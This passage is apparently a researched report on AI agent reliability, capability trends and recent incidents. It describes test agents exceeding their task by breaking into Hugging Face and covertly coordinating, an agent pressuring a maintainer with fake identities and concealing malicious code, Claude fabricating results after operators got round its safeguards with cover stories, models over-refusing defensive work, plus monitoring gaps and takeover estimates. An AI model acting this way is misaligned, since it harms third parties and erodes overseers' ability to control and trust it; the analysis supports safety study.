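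Its main example is an airline agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two. The agent has no harmful goal and nobody has attacked it, but the airline has lost control of its refund policy. A dishonest customer can also exploit the inconsistency by asking again, just as an attacker using an unreliable agent can rerun it until it succeeds. If the airline's agent wrongly approves a forbidden refund 10% of the time, and requests are independent, a customer who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one approval.

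Unreliability is more dangerous when an agent can't detect when it is likely to be wrong, because it then can't judge when to call a person. If agents use each other's output, one agent's mistake can end up in the work of all the others. The damage ranges from an answer in the wrong format to a deleted database.

Even the newest models in the Princeton study broke some rules. According to Arachne, GPT-5.5 committed medium- or high-severity violations on 6% of tasks and Opus 4.7 on 12%. Rabanser and colleagues list their use of an AI model to judge violations as a weakness of their method. On τ-bench, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

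Some failures look like successes. Arachne also cites SusVibes, a test with 200 programming tasks. The coding tool Cursor with Claude Fable 5 produced working code 72.6% of the time but met the security standard only 29% of the time. A company that checks only whether the code runs would accept much of the insecure code, and an attacker could find the flaws later.

Whether unreliability protects people therefore depends on how those in charge respond to it. Suppose an agent gets 90% of its tasks right and a reviewer catches 95% of its mistakes, so 0.5% of tasks end in an uncaught mistake. The agent then improves to 99%, so the company drops the reviewer. Now 1% of tasks end in an uncaught mistake, twice the earlier rate, although the agent fails a tenth as often. If the company also gives it ten times as much work, the number of uncaught mistakes rises twentyfold.

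Agents may therefore do the most accidental damage when they work well enough that people trust them but still fail too often to justify that trust. The Princeton University group similarly warns that the reliability gap widens as agents take on more consequential work. It recommends minimum reliability scores before an agent moves from a sandbox to live use, regular retesting as models change, and ways to undo an agent's actions. The reviewer in the example would have mattered less if the company could have reversed the mistakes.

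### Better systems get more trust

The risk from a system with harmful aims may also grow as it improves. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives several reasons. More capable models may do more of their reasoning in forms that people can't read, which would make it easier for them to work against their developers undetected. Companies will also give better models more freedom, because they now restrict models and check their work mostly because the models aren't good enough to justify anything else. Finally, a model needs skill to escape a company's control or quietly sabotage its safety research, and it would need much more to take over from humans.

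If organisations withhold power from AI because it is unreliable, they will give it more power as it becomes reliable. Slow adoption therefore offers protection only while AI remains unreliable.

Redwood Research gives rough numbers for this, assuming that developers take no special precautions against less obvious forms of misalignment. AI that tripled the pace of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The figure is about 5% for AI that made research ten times faster, and 25% for AI just able to do all of the research itself. These are one forecaster's guesses, described as very uncertain, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. The hundredfold rise from the lowest figure to the highest matters more to the argument than any single figure.

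The main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is over what good behaviour in minor jobs proves. They argue in the first Knight First Amendment Institute essay that a system which misreads its instructions would fail early, and that deception is an engineering problem, with better AI also helping to detect it. Minor jobs are a good way to screen out incompetent systems, but they are much less likely to expose the kind of model Redwood Research worries about, which understands what its developers want and behaves well until it has more freedom.

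Reliability scores can't settle this dispute because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share. A higher reliability score for such an agent would indicate greater risk. Evidence about what models do when they believe nobody is checking would bear on the dispute far more directly.

### Do warnings lead to action?

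Unreliability might still reduce risk if clumsy systems fail in public before competent ones succeed. Suppose 100 AI systems secretly intend to do harm, and each has to judge when it is ready. All of them need 24 months, but their estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of five months. On average, the most overconfident system acts after about 11 or 12 months, less than half the time it needs, and its failure alerts everyone to the other 99. The same reasoning applies to people who overestimate what AI can do for them and try to misuse it too early.

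The argument is weaker if there are few systems or if they make the same mistakes. With only three systems, the first acts after about 20 months on average. A hundred copies of one model might all misjudge their readiness in the same way, as repeated attempts by one agent often fail together. Rapid progress would also shorten the time between the first clumsy attempt and a competent one. A clumsy enough attempt may also reassure people instead of alarming them.

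Past warnings have not always led to prompt regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where regulators acted slowly despite years of complaints. They say this is partly because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than a road accident to a faulty car. An agent's failure may be a useful warning only if people can tell what caused it.

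In a recent case with a fairly clear cause, OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without permission in July 2026. By 23 July, the House of Representatives had a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

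*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes the lawsuit and Senate hearing that followed the breach. On 29 September, an advocacy group asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. At the hearing the next day, subcommittee chairman Josh Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead.

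The incident clearly got politicians' attention, but a proposed bill, a hearing and a pending lawsuit don't limit what any agent can do. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that existing law might not give a clear answer even on who pays. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) urged the government to examine systemic failures as a step towards regulation, so rules were still some way off. In May, in their second Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had complained that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate supported, such as transparency and auditing.

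A binding rule, a budget or a technical change would be better evidence that warnings work, provided it addresses the incident's cause and nobody had planned it beforehand. Similar incidents should then become rarer or less harmful relative to how much people use agents, since a simple count might rise with use even if each agent had become safer. If another company's agents later caused the same kind of breach through the same kind of weakness, the warning argument would be weaker.

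Testing this requires a record of failures, including minor ones. Aviation has a system for reporting incidents anonymously, and the Princeton University group recommends something similar for AI agents. Without such a system, a company can keep its near misses private, and other companies may discover the same problem only through an accident.

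## What harm have error-prone AI agents done so far?

The public record of harm from AI agents is short, and most of it was reported by the companies and institutes whose own models or systems were involved. In two large operations, agents broke into real organisations despite making many mistakes. In a third, their attacks on people and projects on the internet failed. Simulated attacks and laboratory trials provide some evidence of what agents could do, but their conditions differ from those of a real attack.

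### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve secret text. OpenAI kept the agents in a sandbox but switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most the models could do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 95% of the agents in the attack that followed ran on a research model OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

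Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30% to 40% of its programs, the specified flaw doesn't give an attacker a way in. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and many turned to Artifactory, a server inside OpenAI from which they could install software. On 8 July, one agent found that it could leave messages there by writing them in the names of new folders. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but by 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

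According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. On 10 July, one agent found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return private files, including credentials for the company's internal systems. Another agent then found a way to run its own commands on those servers. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator access to several clusters, or groups of linked computers.

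The damage was limited. Agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and copied four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline, which lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents opened. All five seemed to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with public models. The company still had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the agents also got into four accounts on other services.

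### What the agents got wrong

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from a period of four and a half days, or almost three a minute, and Forlini quotes its finding that most of them failed. The attack still came close to meeting the conditions under which a low success rate is enough. Each attempt took the agents almost no effort, a server either ran a command or didn't, and the agents failed thousands of times before anyone shut them out.

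The message board also let agents copy each other's successes. Suppose each agent had a 0.5% chance of finding a particular way in. If 700 agents tried independently, there would be a 97% chance that at least one found it and could share it with the rest. The real attack roughly followed this pattern, with individual agents finding the credentials, the file-reading trick and the way to run commands, and others reproducing them. METR cautions that it is hard to tell how much coordination helped overall. The agents sometimes clashed over shared tools, and several crashed their own machines during experiments.

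The agents' largest error, which motivated the whole project, was to conclude from the ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended flaw. OpenAI had not set up such a check. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they could have submitted the flags and cheated on the test without attacking anyone. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat the nonexistent check, and broke into Hugging Face partly to learn how it worked.

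Hugging Face's engineers inferred instead that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR thinks that understanding the scorer was the stronger motive, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. METR's account is probably the better one, because its investigators could search the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from logs of what the agents did. But METR's investigators had only six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts to cover. They left most of the reading to other AI agents, which made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while.

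Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they acknowledged in their reasoning that doing so was outside their task and unethical. Even so, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part. This is evidence that the agents were inclined to attack as well as capable of it, although some may have treated requests on the board as instructions. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

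The agents' goals also limited the damage. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that the agent used a "dry run" setting, which simulates an action without carrying it out, for every destructive command it sent to the company's cloud systems. A criminal with the same access could have deleted data or demanded a ransom.

The agents' errors made the clean-up harder. Hugging Face's responders could not distinguish leftover test code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence, so they rebuilt the affected systems from clean copies. SANS warns defenders to expect more evidence partly made up by attacking agents. Safeguards also hindered the analysis. Hugging Face first asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but they refused much of the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight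 model.

These agents were skilled enough to find several previously unknown flaws, so we can infer little from the incident about systems that lack such skills. It does show that a skilled system can break into a real company even when it fails at most of what it tries and misunderstands its own situation.

### Who noticed, and when

The attack faded before OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and by early that morning all 11 main coordinators had gone. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI had seen several signs of trouble by then, and it acknowledges in its report that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

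| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Did not recognise the wider significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Traced the activity to ExploitGym, but let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic knocked out Artifactory | Found that agents had gained administrator access, closed the gaps it knew of, and restarted tests on 7 July |
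| 8–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | An alert revealed agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the test and connected it to the break-in |

The early incidents were clumsy failures that might have served as warnings. OpenAI's staff treated them mainly as faults in one server, so they fixed the server and ran the agents again.

### Espionage with invented results

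People directed the other successful operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company links to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

The operators got round Claude's training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, mostly with standard hacking tools that anyone can download. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an attack and exploring the target's network, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes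 reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have stolen credentials that didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it reported, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic nevertheless confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions", and the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. If a handful means four or five, the group got into about 13% to 17% of its targets. It could ignore the failed attempts and keep the data from the successful ones. The operators filtered out the false claims in reviews that took a few minutes per stage.

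The campaign is weaker evidence about what agents can do alone, because people chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attack. Anthropic is the only first-hand source for these figures, and it could see only the work that went through Claude. Its monitoring eventually detected the campaign because the activity went on for so long, and the company banned the accounts over the next ten days as it identified them.

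Within a year, agents had carried out attacks without human reviewers, including the Hugging Face break-in. Earlier that month, the security company Sysdig said it had documented the first fully autonomous ransomware attack, in which an agent carried out the extortion attempt itself. Both are among the few documented cases, according to Fortune (2026).

### An attack that people stopped

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident in late July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI gave the models open internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the simulation and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them against real people. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, or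 about one in five, and the tenth was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several fake identities to pressure one of them. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages with harmful attachments. One agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

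A maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. A member of the public suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team ended all the runs within an hour, but agents had been taking such actions since 25 July. AISI has found no resulting harm.

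Open-source projects review outside contributions to catch problems like this, so the maintainer's refusal was not simply luck. But it depended on one person's judgement, and AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. An agent that tried enough projects would probably find a less careful reviewer.

AISI's own detection depended more on luck. The agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, and the unusual traffic triggered a general security alert. AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, so an agent that didn't need Tor might have continued for longer.

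Impossible tasks again contributed to the misbehaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, it is unclear how far the model recognised that its targets were real people.

Anthropic identified four other incidents during security tests of its models. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. An agent in that position can harm real people while following its instructions correctly. Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no others as serious.

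The incidents at OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic all happened during hacking tests with safeguards switched off. They show what agents can do in those conditions, but not how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Testers can measure success rates better on AISI's simulated networks, because they can reset the networks and repeat the same attack. One exercise is a 32-step attack on a company's network. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second exercise, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

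If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 60% success rate for the whole attack would mean the agent got through each step 98.4% of the time, including any retries. The agent must therefore be very dependable at individual steps or good at recovering from mistakes.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Six successes are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, and three successes with a rate from about 7% to 65%. Both models can sometimes finish the attack, but these results don't show which does so more often.

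The networks also had no defenders looking for intruders or trying to remove them, and the agents were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. If a defender had a 5% chance of noticing each of the 32 steps and stopped the attack as soon as it noticed one, the agent would get through all the steps unnoticed only 19% of the time. Combined with its 60% success rate on an undefended network, that would give it about a 12% chance of success.

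Hugging Face's AI-assisted intrusion detection system detected the break-in, but only after agents had spread through several clusters over a weekend. Real defences vary, so the simulations are a better guide to what might happen to an organisation with little monitoring than to one with an alert security team.

### Unauthorised agents inside AI companies

Before the summer's incidents, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the related danger that agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used and monitored them.

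METR assessed whether the agents had the means, motive, and opportunity to start rogue deployments despite the companies' safeguards. It concluded that they could plausibly start small ones but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

The process had weaknesses. A company could withdraw without outsiders knowing, and could remove private information about itself. METR also acknowledges that it wanted to preserve its working relationships with the companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that had little bearing on its conclusions.

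The events at OpenAI a few months later partly fit this assessment. The company had launched the agents itself, but it didn't know that hundreds of them were working together on projects of their own. The collaboration was fragile, in that it shrank as soon as many of the runs ended. But ending those runs didn't remove the key material and code that the agents had left in Artifactory. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found this material and used it to regain administrator access.

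### Why biology is different

Frequent failure is a much bigger obstacle in laboratory biology than in hacking, because attempts are slow and errors are hard to spot. A person with a 5% chance of success per eight-week attempt would need 14 attempts, or more than two years, for an even chance of succeeding once, assuming they learned nothing along the way.

AI does help novices with the written part of the work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that novices with access to AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible laboratory instructions for recreating a virus, compared with novices who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean the AI group was 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If, say, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would correspond to 54% of the AI group.

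*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. In a real laboratory, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

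The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. At growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, but that gap could have been chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial found no clear sign that the large gains in written work carry over to the laboratory, but it was too small to rule out a substantial benefit.

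The two studies also measured different things. A novice can have a sound protocol and still contaminate a sample or misjudge when cells are ready, and a text-based assistant may not detect either mistake. Better models could narrow the gap by diagnosing failed experiments from photographs or asking the right questions, helping users learn more from each slow attempt. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so neither can show how much late-2026 models would help a novice.

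## How quickly do low success rates rise?

In the break-in experiment by Air and colleagues, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% over nine months of model releases. One task can't show whether that pace is typical. Time horizons provide broader evidence because they compare models on many tasks of different lengths. With some further assumptions, we can also use them to roughly forecast how fast the success rate on a particular task will rise.

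### How to estimate a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by timing paid professionals, who have about five years of experience on average and do each task as quickly as they can. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times. An ordinary average would make the lengths about 25% greater, according to METR's discussion of the method's limitations, and counting failed attempts would increase them too.

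An agent then attempts each task, usually six times, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the last step is to fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's successes and failures. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. It can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

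where t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%. For a success rate of 80%, (t/h)^b has to be 1/4. If b is 1, that happens at a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if b is smaller, the task has to be shorter still.

Measured values of b are well below 1. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours, six times its 80% horizon of 49 minutes. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is 12 hours, about ten times the 80% horizon of 70 minutes. These ratios imply that b is about 0.77 for Opus 4.5 and 0.59 for Opus 4.6.

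The curves are this shallow because the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how difficult an AI finds it. Agents fail some tasks that people finish quickly, and they easily complete others that take people hours. Success rates therefore decline gradually as tasks get longer, and failures become rare only on much shorter tasks.

The gap between the two horizons is less certain than either figure suggests. Because h and b determine the whole curve, improvement on very long tasks can flatten an agent's curve and lower its estimated 80% horizon, even if the agent does as well as before on short tasks. Some of the tenfold gap for Opus 4.6 may come from this effect of how the curve is fitted.

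### The trend so far

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

METR originally estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. The long-run estimate hardly changed, but the recent trend became steeper, partly because the tasks had changed. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old set and 131 days on the new one.

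AISI tracks hacking separately, using tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* focuses on the 80% horizon and includes an 80% trend calculated from METR's data, which allows a comparison with software tasks.

| Tasks | Success level | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, METR | 50% | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
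| Software, METR | 50% | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Software, METR | 50% | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| Software, METR data analysed by AISI | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| Hacking, AISI's November 2025 estimate | 80% | Up to November 2025 | 8 months |
| Hacking, AISI's February 2026 estimate | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |

The recent estimates range from about three months to just under five. METR bases the shortest on few models and gives no margin of error for it. AISI's February estimate dropped suddenly from eight months, but it does not depend heavily on any one model. Leaving out any single model moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

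Two later models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, far exceeded AISI's trend. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Mythos Preview also improved between the two versions AISI tested, so capability can rise without a new model release.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than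 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### From doubling times to success rates

A doubling time describes how task lengths grow, while an attacker or a customer usually cares about the success rate on one task. Ord's constant-risk model, in which every extra minute of work carries the same risk, connects the two:

success rate = 2^(−t/h).

Suppose a task is eight times as long as the best agent's 50% horizon. In this model, the agent succeeds once in 2⁸ (256) attempts, or about 0.4% of the time. If the horizon doubles, the task is only four times as long as the horizon, and the agent succeeds once in 2⁴ (16) attempts, or about 6% of the time. Every doubling replaces the success rate with its square root, so the next two doublings raise it to one in 4 and then one in 2.

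That makes low success rates rise very fast and high ones very slowly. The first doubling makes success 16 times as likely, while the fourth raises the success rate only from 50% to 71%. After that, each doubling cuts the failure rate roughly in half.

The table below assumes a doubling time of four months. The third column gives the number of independent attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success under the constant-risk model. The last column uses METR's curve instead, with the steepness implied by Opus 4.5's two horizons.

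| Months from now | Constant-risk model | Attempts needed | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 766 | 17% |
| 4 | 6% | 47 | 25% |
| 8 | 25% | 11 | 37% |
| 12 | 50% | 5 | 50% |
| 16 | 71% | 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 84% | 2 | 75% |
| 24 | 92% | 2 | 83% |
| 36 | 99% | 1 | 96% |

Under the constant-risk model, the agent would become useful after about four months to someone who can easily retry many times, since 47 attempts would then be enough, but someone who needs it to work 99% of the time would have to wait three years. In between, the agent can do the task sometimes but not dependably. At 12 months, its chance of succeeding five times in a row is still only 3%. We would therefore expect reliability to lag behind capability, as it did in the Princeton study.

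The length of that period depends on the doubling time. Reaching 99% takes about nine doublings, or a little over two years if the horizon doubles every three months and more than five years if it doubles every seven. Success rates on some tasks may rise faster than either trend implies. With a four-month doubling time, going from 6% to 81% would take about 15 months, but the models in the break-in experiment took nine months.

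On METR's curve, the agent's success rate starts at 17%, so useful attacks could come much earlier than the constant-risk model implies. But the rate also rises more slowly above 50%, taking almost four years to reach 99%. On the flatter curve of Opus 4.6, it starts at 22% and takes nearly five years to reach 99%.

These are averages over many tasks of the same length, and the agent may never solve some of them, as METR's results for GPT-5 suggest. The success rate on a particular task could therefore stay at zero for years, then rise abruptly once a model acquires the missing skill.

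METR's curve is the better guide to an average task, because measured success on long tasks falls more slowly than the constant-risk model predicts. For a single dangerous task, neither curve can replace testing that task. How long a task takes people also doesn't always predict whether models will succeed at it. METR notes that when OpenAI tested models on freelance software jobs, the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, had no correlation with the models' success rate.

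The forecast is least certain about when success rates will reach 99%. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would appear to be zero. Nobody has a set of tasks that good, so the last few rows of the table extend curves that researchers fitted mainly to much lower success rates.

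### Weak points in the measurements

Long tasks matter most for current models, but testers have few of them. The January version of METR's task set had 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. The other 26 lengths were estimates. AISI had six tasks of at least eight hours, the longest taking 12 hours. It had timed experts on just over a third of its whole set.

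Random errors in these lengths shouldn't matter much, because METR's tasks range from a few seconds to many hours. A consistent error on the long tasks would matter more. If people finish those tasks faster than METR estimates, then its horizon estimates for recent models are too high, and progress in 2025 was slower than it looked.

The estimate for any one model is imprecise because there are so few long tasks. METR's January estimate of Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes, with a plausible range of 170 to 729 minutes. If horizons double every four months, that range spans more than eight months of progress. The trend is much better established than the estimate for any one model because it covers models whose horizons differ by a factor of thousands.

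The calculations are also becoming more sensitive to technical choices. In March, METR (2026) corrected an error that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models, lowering them by up to 20%. That is just over a month of progress, which hardly affects a forecast that runs for years but would affect a claim that one new model is slightly ahead of another.

Limits on computing can make agents look weaker than they are. To keep its results comparable over time, AISI uses a simple harness and limits each agent to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task. With that limit, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed on 80% of hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt despite the limit. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI's simulated network attacks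 allow up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably keep improving beyond that, so an attacker who can use more tokens may already have a higher success rate than AISI has measured.

Clean test settings have the opposite effect. The tasks rarely require knowledge of an organisation or cooperation with other people. Testers also tend to choose tasks that they expect models to manage within a year or two, which may favour work where progress is fastest. Companies train models heavily on automatically scored problems, so a good result on such a task may overstate what the model can do elsewhere.

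Time horizons can differ greatly between fields. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve reading and using a computer screen than for software tasks. If both double every four months, screen-based work is about two years behind software. An attack that depends on a weak skill as well as a strong one may therefore fail far more often than we would expect from the software horizon.

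### Is progress speeding up?

If the doubling time is constant, the horizon already grows exponentially, adding more hours each year. Acceleration means that the doubling time itself is getting shorter. METR's figures are some evidence of acceleration, because the doubling time since 2024 is less than half the long-run one.

The scale might distort the comparison. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human completion time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

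Based on the horizons that Understanding AI lists, the 50% horizon took about 21 months to rise from 4 minutes to 40, or a little over six months per doubling. It then took about 14 months to rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours, or less than three and a half months per doubling, even though Fithian's analysis suggests that this second stretch is harder.

A faster pace might be temporary. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd wrote that it was too early to tell and that Mythos Preview's results might reflect a one-off increase in training compute. A company can't repeat such an increase indefinitely. But if AI is speeding up the research itself, each improvement can help produce the next, and the pace could keep rising.

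METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, METR's researchers examined internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

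The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

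The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The lower figure is also consistent with Anthropic having sped up more than its competitors.

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against a one-off increase in computing power as the cause, at least at Anthropic.

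Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR has some independence, since it took no payment for the work and could disclose that the redactions had affected its evidence. Anthropic's unreleased models also matter to the result, because they make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that public models alone could support that view.

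A doubling of overall progress would require AI to help researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate:

- Better models come from better methods and from more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
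- Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become more productive by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
- Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more help. Cotra's guess for the current gain is about tenfold.

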